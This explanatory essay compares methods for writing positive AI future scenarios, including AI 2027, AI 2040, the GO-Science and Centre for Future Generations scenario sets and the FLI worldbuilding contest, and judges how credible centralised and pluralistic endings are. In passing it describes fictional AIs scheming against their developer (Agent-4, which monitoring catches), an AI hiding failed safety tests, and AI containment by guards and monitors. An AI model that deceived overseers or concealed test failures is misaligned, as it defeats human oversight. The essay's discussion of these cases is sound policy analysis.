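# Positive AI future scenarios: how they are built, and how credible their centralised and pluralistic endings are

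## What a positive AI scenario is, and what separates its endings

A positive AI scenario is a dated, step-by-step story in which advanced AI arrives and the outcome is good but not perfect. Researchers, charities and government offices write such stories to work out what would have to happen for AI to go well, and to give people something specific to debate about AI policy. The stories differ in who holds power at the end. In some, a handful of governments or companies control what anyone may build, while in others capable AI is widely distributed and nobody can give orders to everybody else.

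Two scenarios from the AI Futures Project, an American research nonprofit, show how much such scenarios can vary. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research in 2027 and what would follow. It has a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they were aiming for predictive accuracy and recommended neither ending. Its successor, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, came out on 9 July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In it, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and hold off superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project presents this as what governments should do, but does not expect them to do it.

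The newer text, by the same authors, sums up *AI 2027* as a prediction of "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". The branch they once wrote as hopeful is therefore now among the outcomes to avoid. Survival alone does not make an ending good, and much of the disagreement over positive scenarios is about what else an ending needs.

### The working vocabulary

*Compute* means the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI. The amount used for training has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), and at that pace it grows about a thousandfold in five years. Because compute is physical, inspectors can count chips and a government can cut the power to a data centre, which is why so many scenarios base their rules on hardware.

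An *intelligence explosion* is rapid progress that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the AI Futures Project's first milestone toward one is the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering. Since much of AI research is software engineering, such a system speeds up the development of its successor, and the successor then speeds up development again.

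Whether the loop accelerates depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find. In the simplest economic model, the growth rate of AI technology is proportional to R^λ × A^(−β), where A is the level of the technology, R is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort raises the growth rate, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. While humans do the research, R grows slowly, which limits progress. Once AI does it, R rises roughly in step with A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth then accelerates if λ is larger than β and fades if it is smaller. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* extends this kind of model to many sectors, where research in one field raises the productivity of research in others and higher output funds more research.

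CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. It warned that new data may not settle the question, because each camp starts from different assumptions about how AI research works. The early part of the loop has already begun, though. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told the Lawfare podcast in August 2026 that AI was already writing huge amounts of code at OpenAI and Anthropic, although neither company had fully automated its research.

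*Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Kokotajlo adds that it would also be faster and cheaper. His group calls systems that have just passed the best experts "top-expert-dominating AI" and keeps "superintelligence" for more capable systems. The boundary between the two is hard to define, but it matters in *AI 2040*, where the world pauses AI development for years just below superintelligence. According to *AI 2040*, guards and monitors could contain a genius-level AI in a locked-down data centre, but not a superintelligence.

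*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers or users intend. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) documents that people use the word for different things. In the weakest sense, an AI is aligned if it does the tasks its users set, so better alignment means better task performance. Scenario writers need a stricter sense, because the failure they fear most is a system that does every task well while concealing other aims. Alignment also leaves open the political problem of whom a perfectly obedient superintelligence obeys. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he worries that a chief executive with an army of such systems might be able to take over the country.

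*Verification* is how one party to a deal checks that the others are keeping it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) count as verification any process or tool that raises one party's confidence in another, usually by detecting violations. Most stories about international restraint depend on it. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains, a state that limits its own AI while a rival carries on may fall behind, so it has little reason to start unless it can check that the rival is doing the same. Many of the ideal technical methods did not exist when Scher and Thiergart wrote, but they thought physical inspection of data centres could often be used instead.

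### Scenario, forecast, plan, utopia

Futures researchers have never agreed on what a scenario is. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol (2018) traces complaints about the confusion back to 1991. For AI, a workable definition is a concrete account of how events could unfold, written for others to examine and not necessarily as a prediction. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), is a clear example. It contains five narratives about 2030, built by combining six uncertainties, and the office declined to estimate how likely any of them is. The office also left out any action by the British government so that officials could test their own policies against each narrative.

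A *forecast* is a claim about what will probably happen. In *Baseline Analysis*, the futurist Peter Bishop contrasts the single-valued prediction, which the public and policymakers prefer because it is easy to grasp, with the set of plausible alternatives that futurists offer. *AI 2027* has elements of both. Kokotajlo calls it a "scenario forecast", in which the writers at each point wrote down what they thought was most likely to happen next.

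Readers can easily miss that a story built this way may be unlikely as a whole even if each step is likely. If a story has ten steps and each has a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole chain is under 3 per cent. Kokotajlo and colleagues did write that they were depicting one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they also added a note explaining that 2027, the year in the title, had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of tasks, as a person can), but that their median estimates were somewhat later. The possibility of long delays pushes the median back without changing the most likely year.

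A *plan* sets out who should do what, with no guarantee that they will. Planners often make one by *backcasting*, starting from a desired end state and working backwards to the steps that would lead there. GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) recommends backcasting to counter "present bias", the habit of planning from today's constraints.

A *prescriptive scenario* is a plan written as a story, showing both what its authors recommend and what they think would follow. *AI 2040* explicitly presents the adoption of the deal as a recommendation and the effects of the deal as predictions. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and some passages of its successor, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the story assumes America acts wisely but has every other country behave believably and cheat when it has reason to.

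Critics can challenge such a text in two ways, which call for different evidence. They may doubt that any president would sign the deal. The text's authors largely agree, putting the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, according to the interview with Kokotajlo that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Critics may also doubt that the deal would work once signed, which is the part the authors do claim to predict.

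A *utopia* describes a good society without showing how it came about. GO-Science warns people who run futures workshops against both utopian and dystopian extremes, because most futures will mix the appealing with the disturbing, and suggests asking what the downside of any rosy picture is. A hopeful scenario that is not a utopia needs to show how the good society comes about, with dates, decisions and people who have reasons to act as they do. It also needs to include downsides such as losses, conflicts and mistakes.

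By that standard *AI 2040* does fairly well. Governments carry out the plan imperfectly and "only in the nick of time". By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that he expected massive social disruption, some good and some bad, and he put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if the world adopts the plan. The middle of the story does less well. In it, millions to billions of genius-level AIs cure diseases and make everyone rich, which Alexander himself calls a "pleasant fantasy". A review on LessWrong, *Plan A by AI 2040*, describes the text as halfway between science fiction and a draft treaty, and says it probably errs as science fiction does, by making the future more familiar and easier to understand than the real one will be.

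### Why hopeful stories are scarce

The Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on the risks of powerful technologies, says in *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* that positive visions are "in short supply". It has tried to encourage more of them with a worldbuilding contest in 2022, a screenwriting competition, a course that teaches backcasting, and a site with 13 AI scenarios, good and bad. Alexander complains in Astral Codex Ten that people cannot even picture what AI going well would look like.

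People agree more readily on what counts as a disaster than on what counts as flourishing. Human extinction and a permanent world dictatorship are failures under almost any set of values, but describing a good future requires choosing among values. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three manifestos and found three different ideas of a better future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction, puts safety and survival first. The investor Marc Andreessen wants endless growth and abundance. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants technology that is accountable to marginalised communities and that they have the right to refuse.

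Three texts are too few to show how common each view is, and they complicate the contrast a little. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks for strict global limits to prevent disaster, but those limits come close to the stagnation and overregulation that Andreessen fears most. Agreement on what to avoid covers the most extreme outcomes but declines quickly for less extreme ones.

A positive scenario is also harder to write than a warning, because every step has to work, whereas a warning needs only one plausible way for things to fail. At each step the writer has to name someone who gives something up, such as a company that publishes its secrets or a state that lets in foreign inspectors. The AI Futures Project adds that few advocates examine their favourite policy closely, because they are likely to find embarrassing faults in it. Even a positive scenario can be presented to the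 public as a warning, as when Axios covered *AI 2040* under a headline that began "New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence".

### Four questions to put to an ending

Debate about endings tends to be reduced to a choice between control and pluralism. Oldenburg and Papyshev report that writers on existential risk advocate centralised control while accelerationists reject regulation, and they argue that such framings narrow the range of policies people consider. Analysts sometimes use the same contrast to chart scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, arranges five AI scenarios by the speed of progress and by how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. The chart is useful, but its measure of concentration covers only who builds the systems.

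GO-Science scores distribution, security and cooperation separately, and the scores come apart. In its "Open Frontier" scenario, distribution gets the top mark of 5, because many companies and nations compete at the frontier. Security gets a 2, because attackers generally outpace defenders. In "Transformation Economy", AI systems are mostly safe, yet the profits largely flow out of Britain. One scale running from control to pluralism would hide both facts. Four questions bring them out:

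- **Who builds advanced AI?** One project, a few companies, or many organisations in many countries.
- **Who sets its limits?** Whoever decides how capable the next system may be and what it may do.
- **Who can stop a violator?** Whoever can detect a breach and has the power to end it. The answer may be nobody.
- **Who receives the gains?** Income, and also access to the systems themselves.

*AI 2040* shows how an ending can centralise control over AI's limits while distributing its development and gains. In its mid-2030s, dozens of companies around the world build frontier AI. Washington and Beijing jointly raise the ceiling on what these companies may build, with other countries as what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". If their deal collapses, each can destroy the data centres the other has built since making it. People who have lost their jobs receive a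 "citizen's dividend", and other countries receive a share of the new wealth.

The questions also give the two usual labels a definite meaning. In a *control-heavy ending*, a few people or bodies decide what advanced AI is built and can stop everyone else. In a *pluralistic ending*, many independent actors hold advanced AI and none can dictate to the rest. Neither definition specifies how the gains from AI are shared, so a small council could share wealth generously while a market with a thousand developers could leave most people poor. But if people receive an income from AI and have no say over its limits or how those limits are enforced, they depend on the continued goodwill of those who do, so a generous ending of that kind is less secure than it looks.

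The answers can also change within a single story. In Alexander's account of Plan A, governments around 2040 give AIs that they trust to be aligned the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while humans keep control of day-to-day policy. At the level that matters most, the power to stop a violator then passes from two governments to the AIs.

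## Choosing the premises, the branch points and the endings

A writer of branching scenarios has to decide what is true at the start, where the story divides and how each branch ends. Writers make these decisions in different orders. Some list the open questions about AI and combine possible answers, some start from the present and write forward, and some begin with the ending they want. The order affects which hopeful futures get into the finished set, sometimes for reasons unrelated to their likelihood.

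### Combining uncertainties

This method starts with a list of factors that are important and hard to predict. GO-Science used six for its June 2026 report: how capable AI becomes, how widely developers and users share access to it, how secure it is, how far people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces and how well countries cooperate. Planners then give each factor a few possible levels and treat every combination as a candidate future. Six factors with three levels each give 3^6 = 729 candidates. GO-Science scores its factors on a five-point scale, which allows 5^6 = 15,625. That is too many to write up, so the final scenarios depend heavily on how planners narrow the candidates to a handful.

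GO-Science describes the narrowing of scenarios most fully for its earlier set, made in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. Five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each gave 32 combinations. Staff checked every outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that were implausible or self-contradictory, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most varied and informative.

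Testing outcomes in pairs saves a great deal of work, because if two levels cannot occur together, every combination containing both can be discarded. In the three-level version, each such pair appears in 81 of the 729 combinations, because the other four factors can still vary freely (3^4 = 81). However, a pair may look contradictory when it is only unfamiliar. GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, but concedes that high capability could go with low adoption if law, culture or restricted access held AI back. Excluding that pair would also exclude futures that many readers would call good, in which AI is very capable but most people keep their jobs because institutions adopt it slowly.

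The Centre for Future Generations has published a fuller record of its choices. Its researchers began with 25 factors and kept nine that they considered important for policy and reasonably independent of one another. They dropped public backlash against AI, for instance, because they thought it mattered mainly by making a treaty more likely, and job losses because these follow largely from how autonomous AI becomes. Each of the nine is a yes-or-no question with a threshold. Automated AI research counts as a yes if AI agents could make the whole research process at least three times faster. A safety agreement counts as a yes if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, accept binding limits. The nine questions give 512 possible combinations of answers.

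The researchers then ruled out certain pairs and triplets of answers. They judged, for example, that Washington and Beijing would not begin an all-out AI race unless AI was already speeding up its own development. The Centre lists four of these rules. Two cover automated research, alignment and US–China rivalry, and together leave 5 of the 8 possible combinations of those factors. Another leaves 7 of 8 combinations of a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead and a safety agreement. The last leaves 3 of 4 combinations of open models and safeguards against misuse. The ninth factor, whether AI agents are economically useful, is unconstrained. The rules therefore leave 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 of the 512 possible combinations. The researchers reduced these to about ten by grouping similar worlds and deciding which ones policymakers most needed to read about, so they narrowed the set by a much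 larger factor through judgement than through the rules.

| Set | Factors | Levels | Combinations | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, 2023 | 5 | 2 | 32 | 5 scenarios |
| Centre for Future Generations, 2024–25 | 9 | 2 | 512 | 5 scenarios, 10 endings |
| GO-Science, 2026 | 6 | 5 | 15,625 | 5 scenarios |

One of the Centre's four rules was an editorial choice to exclude worlds in which powerful open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) exist without large-scale misuse. The researchers wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable and thought policymakers would learn more from scenarios with misuse. They did not think the excluded worlds were unlikely. An optimistic pluralistic ending may well depend on such a world, so the absence of these worlds from the set is not evidence against that ending.

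*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each of which divides into two endings. The Centre's researchers began with combinations of premises, which describe the world at some date but not how it got there. They then added the history by drafting each scenario year by year. Branch points came late in the process, when some scenarios turned out to share their early years and the researchers gave these the same opening up to the event that separated them.

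Plateau, for example, branches on whether a single training run succeeds. AI progress slows in 2026 as developers run short of good training data and investors lose interest. At the start of 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, bets on one last training run with five times more compute than any public model has used. In the ending called "A bright winter", the run disappoints, AI stocks crash, and cheap, modest, mostly harmless AI spreads into everyday life. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. Four months later another company releases an open-weight model that is almost as good, outsiders strip out its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

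The good ending thus depends on a technical failure. No official or company in the story can choose whether that failure happens, though they can prepare for either result. They make their choices later, and only in the bad branch, where the second company decides to publish its model and governments decide not to stop it. A reader who wants to know what to do about AI will learn more from those decisions than from the branch point.

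Premises also age quickly. The Centre stopped updating its scenarios in April 2025. Plateau assumes that AI agents keep losing track during long tasks, but GO-Science reports measurements by the evaluator METR that point the other way. In March 2024, the best models could complete software tasks of around four minutes about half the time. By February 2026, the length had risen to 12 hours. The measure covers only software tasks, but a plateau beginning in 2026 was already a poor description of progress on them.

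Both organisations also added endings by hand. GO-Science rewrote its whole set for 2026 and introduced one scenario with entirely new themes, "Augmented Growth", to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. In it, people stay involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear and allied countries agree on safety standards, although they struggle to confirm who is complying. The Centre for Future Generations first assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict. Its outside experts argued that the great powers might settle into a long stand-off, so it wrote both endings. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released competitive models, the Centre added an ending to Take-off in which development is spread more widely around the world. These changes were sensible, but they mean that the number of good endings in a set reflects what its editors wanted to cover. Neither organisation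 gave likelihoods, so a reader cannot infer the odds of a good outcome from counting five good endings out of ten.

### Writing forward, period by period

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, without aiming for a particular ending. They began with the period up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next and wrote that, until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again many times. They finished the race ending first, then wrote the hopeful branch, "starting from roughly the same premises". That branch also went through several versions. Throughout, they drew on comments from over 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises.

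This method starts with a description of the present, some trends and a theory of what causes what, and produces a single connected history in which each event has a reason. This is an advantage over a set of combinations, because having to write what happens in the next month tends to expose contradictions that a table of scores would hide.

The weakness is that errors build up. For 2025 and 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues mostly extended straight lines for compute, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research in their story. They thought AI's advance from research engineer to better than any human at every task could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower than they had written it. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives April 2027 as the last moment in the scenario that comes close to a robust prediction. The story branches in October 2027, six months later.

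By then a fictional American company, OpenBrain, depends on a system called Agent-4 for most of its research. Monitoring reveals signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, and someone leaks the safety team's memo to the press. The White House responds by putting government officials on a joint Oversight Committee with the company's leaders. Some researchers want to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in the race ending, but slows down in the hopeful branch.

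Because the whole future depends on one vote, the reader can trace any later difference between the endings to that decision and its consequences. Agent-4's hidden aims, the evidence against it and the rival's position start out roughly the same in both. Plateau does not allow this comparison, because its two endings differ in how well a training method works, which nobody decided. The narrow margin also shows that Kokotajlo and colleagues could imagine the decision going either way. If one member had changed sides, the vote would have been tied, and with two the committee would have voted to stop.

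The vote is only one of several things that have to go right. Before it, the committee has to exist, somebody has to catch Agent-4 scheming, and somebody else has to leak the memo. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought it "very plausible" that nobody would catch such scheming in reality. After the vote, the slowdown also has to work, and that may be the least likely step. A reviewer in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* found "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending.

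The story could also have branched elsewhere. In the race ending, China's leader offers large concessions in November 2027 in return for a treaty to pause AI development, and the American president refuses. If Kokotajlo and colleagues had put the branch point there, the hopeful ending would have been more about diplomacy than company oversight. If they had put it at the moment the monitors caught Agent-4, the ending would have been about research into detecting deception. A branch point therefore amounts to a claim about who can still change the outcome, and when. Other people can dispute that claim by writing their own branch, as David Abecassis, an early contributor of ideas, did. The AI Futures Project also offered $2,500 to anyone who wrote a good alternative scenario.

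The two endings of *AI 2027* were also written somewhat differently. The writers reached the first without aiming for it, but wrote the second to show a more hopeful outcome. Keeping the premises roughly fixed limited how much they could invent for the second ending, but they had its outcome in mind from the start, so it partly resembles the next method.

### Working back from a fixed good ending

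Backcasting starts from the good ending and works back to the present. A 2022 contest shows both the appeal and the problems of this approach. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page, 144 teams from 44 countries competed for up to $100,000 by describing a plausible and attractive world in 2045.

The organisers set the main features of that world in advance. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has existed for five years or more, and AI is changing one sector of the economy after another. America, Europe and China are in an uneasy balance, while India, Africa and South America are rising fast. No major war or global catastrophe has happened, and the outlook is good. Entrants had to write a timeline from 2022 to 2045 showing how this world came about, with at least two events and one statistic for every year. They did not have to work backwards in the strict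 sense, but every timeline had to end in this world. They also wrote two short stories about daily life and answered a list of questions.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* explained that ruling out wars and upheavals would push entrants to work out how the world might avoid them. The organisers asked entrants how people had kept AGI safe, how countries had avoided an arms race, and whether one AI system was far more powerful than the rest or many were about equally powerful.

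The winners answered the question about power quite differently. According to the Future of Life Institute, a team of seven academics won a second prize with "Core Central", a world with a single centralised AGI. In "Hall of Mirrors", which won a third prize, the only true AGI is in strict quarantine and ordinary people use many different lesser systems. Both worlds satisfy the ground rules, so a good ending described only in terms of peace, growth and safety could be the product of either control or pluralism. A backcaster who cares about the difference has to write it into the end state.

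A fixed end state may also be impossible to reach. One commenter on the launch post objected that the first two ground rules hardly fit together, because if superintelligence follows AGI within a couple of years, the world will not still be changing sector by sector five years after AGI. An organiser replied that such a fast takeoff was not certain, and cited Metaculus forecasters who gave about a 20 per cent chance that the step from AGI to superintelligence would take more than 60 months. By that estimate, the contest was exploring a minority of possible futures.

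Another commenter showed that whether the rules can hold depends heavily on definitions. Suppose the world economy doubles over eight years (about 9 per cent growth a year) before it first doubles in two. Suppose also that "AGI" means the AI that exists halfway through the eight-year doubling. Four years of that doubling remain, and the two-year doubling comes after it, so more than six years pass between AGI and the most explosive growth. The rules can hold in that world, but no entrant could make them hold in a world with a faster takeoff.

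Daniel Kokotajlo raised a more general problem in the same discussion, three years before *AI 2027*. Whether the future is good depends partly on things nobody controls, such as how fast AI improves and how hard alignment is. Kokotajlo said that people who have to describe a good future will "fiddle with the knobs" until these things are favourable, and compared this to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. They would have written about a virus that spread less easily and killed fewer people. Governments that planned from those stories might have imposed lockdowns harsh enough to do damage but too mild to stop the disease.

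Kokotajlo's remedy was to keep such background facts realistic and let the good ending come from what people do, however hard that would be. An organiser agreed that stories are interesting when things go well because of people's choices and not by luck. Even so, one finalist admitted in the thread to playing "on easy mode", because in that entry the world adopts prediction markets and other new institutions almost without effort. Michael Vassar, who led the "Hall of Mirrors" team, said on the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast that it was "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive as early as it does in the story and for people to handle it carefully enough to survive.

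The contest still has some value despite these admissions. A backcast timeline lists the conditions for its ending, and readers can ask which of them depend on decisions and which on luck. They have to judge this for themselves because the timeline doesn't label the conditions that way, and an entrant who assumed that alignment is easy may not have noticed.

### One premise, built both ways

An invented example shows how much the direction of work matters. In early 2029, an AI does most of the research at an American company, and a Chinese rival is four months behind. Engineers discover that the AI has been hiding failed safety tests, and they expect a repair to take six months. A regulator must decide whether the company has to stop using the AI until it is repaired. This situation is the premise, the regulator's decision is the branch point, and the scenario will have two endings.

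Working forwards, the writer takes each decision and asks what follows. If the regulator lets the company continue, the AI helps to design its successor, the fault carries over, and by 2030 the engineers can no longer tell whether the systems they rely on are honest. If the regulator orders a stop, the rival catches up in the fourth month. It has no reason to wait, and it uses similar methods, so its AI may well have the same fault. Politicians in Washington panic, and the regulator lifts the order in the fifth month with the repair unfinished. The writer planned one good ending, but both branches end badly because, given this premise, a stop order in one country is not enough.

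The writer works backwards from the good ending. In 2035, companies in both countries run advanced AI that their engineers can check, and no company or government can dictate to the others. To reach that point, both companies must have repaired their systems before building new ones. Each would have delayed building only if it could see that the other was delaying too, which requires inspectors in both countries' data centres by early 2029. If the two governments need a year to negotiate inspections and another to set them up, they have to begin talking in early 2027.

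The branch point is now two years earlier, and two governments make the choice instead of one regulator. The bad ending is now the world in which the talks never began, where the regulator's decision makes little difference. The forward version shows what a decision leads to, but the backward version is more useful to somebody reading in 2026 because it shows what has to be ready before the decision can do any good.

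But the backcaster could reach 2035 more easily by changing the repair time. If the repair takes three months, the American company can stop, fix its AI and start again with a month of its lead left, without inspectors or talks with China. In this example, a company that pauses alone loses its lead only if the repair takes longer than the lead, so choosing a convenient repair time replaces a hard diplomatic problem with a minor delay. Few readers would notice, because three months sounds as reasonable as six. A careful backcaster first estimates such numbers from the available evidence, and then changes only what people decide.

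### Searching for endings that differ

With the methods so far, people can write only a few stories and tend to write the ones that come easily to mind. Scenario workshops usually produce three to five narratives, and the experts in them may look only at familiar futures or stay too close to their first assumption. The evidence that scenario planning corrects these habits is mixed. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) uses a computer program for part of the work.

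Polyscene, by Abdelwahed and colleagues, adapts automated planning, a branch of AI in which software looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. It replaces the goal with a limit on the number of events. The analyst describes the starting situation and lists the events that could happen, with the conditions each one needs and the changes it causes. The analyst also names a few "drivers", the facts whose final values distinguish one future from another. The program returns one story for each distinct combination of final values reachable within the limit. The stories are as varied as a set of combinations, but each also includes the events that lead to its ending.

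The program also tests each story against rules that forecasters normally apply by intuition. One rule requires consistency. In a simplified version of the oil company Shell's 1972 scenario exercise, oil producers can impose an embargo only while their cartel holds together, so the program rejects any story in which the cartel splits and the embargo continues. Another rule requires each action to serve the actor's own aims, respond to something done to the actor, or prepare for a later action that does one of these. Writers of hopeful AI scenarios could use that rule, since it would stop them from having a government sign a treaty merely to advance the plot.

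In their main test, Abdelwahed and colleagues modelled relations among six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or at peace, so there are 2^15 = 32,768 possible patterns. With a limit of five events, the program produced eight scenarios. Three wars broke out among these countries over the next five years, and each is the ending of one scenario. A second test, on shipping routes, included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships away from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. Because the model was built after these events, the tests are better evidence that it can reproduce recent history than that it can anticipate an unknown future.

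Nobody has yet published a Polyscene run about advanced AI, which would be a harder subject. The program can only recombine events that an analyst has thought of, and it does not rank its stories by likelihood. It can also discard good endings, because it counts a story as relevant only if at least one of the analyst's concerns has changed from its starting value by the end. Suppose the only concern is peace between the United States and China. If the two countries come close to war over AI and then agree on a treaty, the story ends in peace, just as it began, and the program would discard it. The analyst can prevent this by adding a concern that the treaty does change, such as whether foreign inspectors have access to data centres.

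## Testing whether a hopeful branch holds together

A hopeful branch can reach its good ending because of an assumption nobody notices, such as a repair taking three months instead of six, so its writers need a way to catch such assumptions. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, written while it was preparing *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project proposes *scenario scrutiny*, which means testing a policy by trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which it makes the world better and seeing where the story stops working. Scenario planners explore many possible futures, whereas people using scenario scrutiny try to break a single plan.

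### Asking what happens next

At every step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. The first question keeps the story from stopping at a moment of triumph, such as the signing of a treaty. The second comes from game theory, where equilibrium means that every actor is already doing what serves it best, given what the others are doing and the limits it faces. If a government in the story could gain by cheating but doesn't, the writer has to let it cheat or explain why it holds back. The AI Futures Project accepts that people act against their interests, through ignorance or because they fail to coordinate, but it wants the writer to state the reason.

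A commenter on the post argued that this still made governments too rational. Leaders act from ego and whim, the commenter said, and a televised insult from Xi Jinping could change American AI policy without changing America's incentives. That is a fair point about leaders, but without the test, a writer could also have presidents sign treaties for no reason. It makes more sense to keep the test and also check whether the story holds up with an erratic leader.

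The AI Futures Project lists six weaknesses that this kind of writing exposes. Empty appeals to values are the easiest to catch. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational development" of AGI must decide, when writing the story, which countries vote, where the data centres are and what happens when a member loses a vote. Some people will have answers, and others will find that they were only expressing approval of democracy.

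Bad analogies take a little longer to spot. Governments now tend to propose retraining because many workers replaced by earlier machines moved into jobs that the new technology had created. In a story where AI does all knowledge work, office staff might move to manual jobs or to jobs where customers want a human. The writer then has to ask whether enough such jobs exist, and how long automated researchers will need to solve robotics and automate the manual work too. The analogy fails once AI can also do the jobs that people are supposed to move into.

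A different fault in "beat China to AGI" is that its advocates seldom examine the consequences. The essayist Gwern asks what America would do after winning if Beijing, a year behind, declared an emergency. Washington could try to hack the Chinese projects, seek approval for air strikes, sell China a licence, or enjoy a year of fast growth until China catches up. Gwern adds that asking the AGIs for an idea is no plan either if they can only suggest options that the government already refuses to carry out.

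Optimistic scenarios often assume that an actor will ignore its own incentives. Countries that sign a safety agreement were racing until they signed, and at least one will probably look for a way out. The AI Futures Project suggests testing the draft with "what if?" questions. What if alignment is much harder than expected, the chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator, or China has time to build its own chip supply chain?

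A policy can also miss the main problem. The group's example is a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause, set in the world of *AI 2027*. OpenBrain has an AI that speeds up its research 50 times but may be misaligned, and its Chinese rival is two months behind. The law may have stopped some reckless product launches earlier, but it does not help anyone decide whether to switch the AI off. Supporters of such laws can reply that they were worried about misuse, or that liability is one part of a larger package, and the group accepts both replies. For a modest measure, it recommends the gentler test of finding a story in which the measure matters and then asking how much the default story had to change to get there.

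The remaining weakness is inconsistency, which the group found in its own drafts. It wanted the United States and China to pause in its scenario before either had an AI that could outdo the best human programmers. A robust pause would be much harder without verification, and much of the technology for verification did not exist. The group therefore added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American crash programme for COVID-19 vaccines, to an earlier year of the scenario. Finding this problem also changed which policies the group wanted real governments to pursue first.

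This is a single case, reported by the method's inventors, but it shows the method finding something that an abstract argument for a pause can easily leave out. The repair made the story consistent by moving the difficulty to an earlier date, since somebody must now fund a crash programme and finish it on time. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. The writer Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the project's own assessment lists core parts of the work as not started or not on track.

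A policy that passes these tests has only met a minimum standard. The AI Futures Project compares the written scenario to the blueprint that a building firm submits with its bid. The client should insist on a blueprint, but it isn't enough to win the firm the contract. The group also admits that writers can become more confident while still being confused about the passages they glossed over.

### Wise by stipulation

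*AI 2040* follows a writing rule that America is wise "by narrative fiat", in Alexander's phrase, while other countries must behave believably. The scenario is meant to advise the American government, so it assumes that the government takes the advice. Everyone else's behaviour is part of what the scenario tests.

China therefore needs a reason to agree, and the writers give it two. Its leaders share some of Washington's fears about AI, and because they are losing the race, an enforced tie would leave them better off. The writers then assume that China cheats as much as it can, by hiding some of its chips and training a military AI on them, and work out how long the deal could last. The equilibrium test is most useful when applied this way, because the scenario then doesn't depend on China's honesty.

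The rule's scope is less clear. The AI Futures Project stipulates only that the plan is put into effect, and describes everything afterwards as prediction. In Alexander's account, however, America "makes only good choices" for the whole story. The difference matters because America adopts the deal in 2029 but has to keep to it through the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. A president who wants to withdraw is the sort of consequence that a test ought to look for.

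Alexander asks where the political will would come from, even with genius-level AIs available to solve the technical problems. The writers' "excuse", as he calls it, is that today's forecasting tools grow into AI advisers that voters, politicians and journalists trust. This prediction is concrete enough to dispute. Voters would have to take advice from AIs while, in the story, other AIs and human guards are watching those same systems because nobody is sure they are loyal. A forecaster can earn trust through its record, but a good record on ordinary questions may not show whether it is honest about AI policy.

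Friedman objects to the stipulation, arguing that a stress test of a policy cannot assume the political transformation the policy depends on. He thinks the writers confuse a shared interest with an incentive-compatible bargain, one that each side does better by keeping than by breaking. Washington and Beijing may both fear an AI that nobody can control and still disagree about who keeps the lead. A deal that offered access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing, and Washington would probably refuse it for that reason. A deal that preserved America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. He also doubts that an American president could carry out the plan, since private firms own the data centres, Congress controls the money and the Senate must consent to treaties.

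The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, relays the same worry about the bargain from two other commentators and concedes that, if they are right, there may be no terms that both sides would accept. He adds that many peace treaties contained concessions that had looked impossible before the signing. He also quotes Kokotajlo's general defence that it is good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

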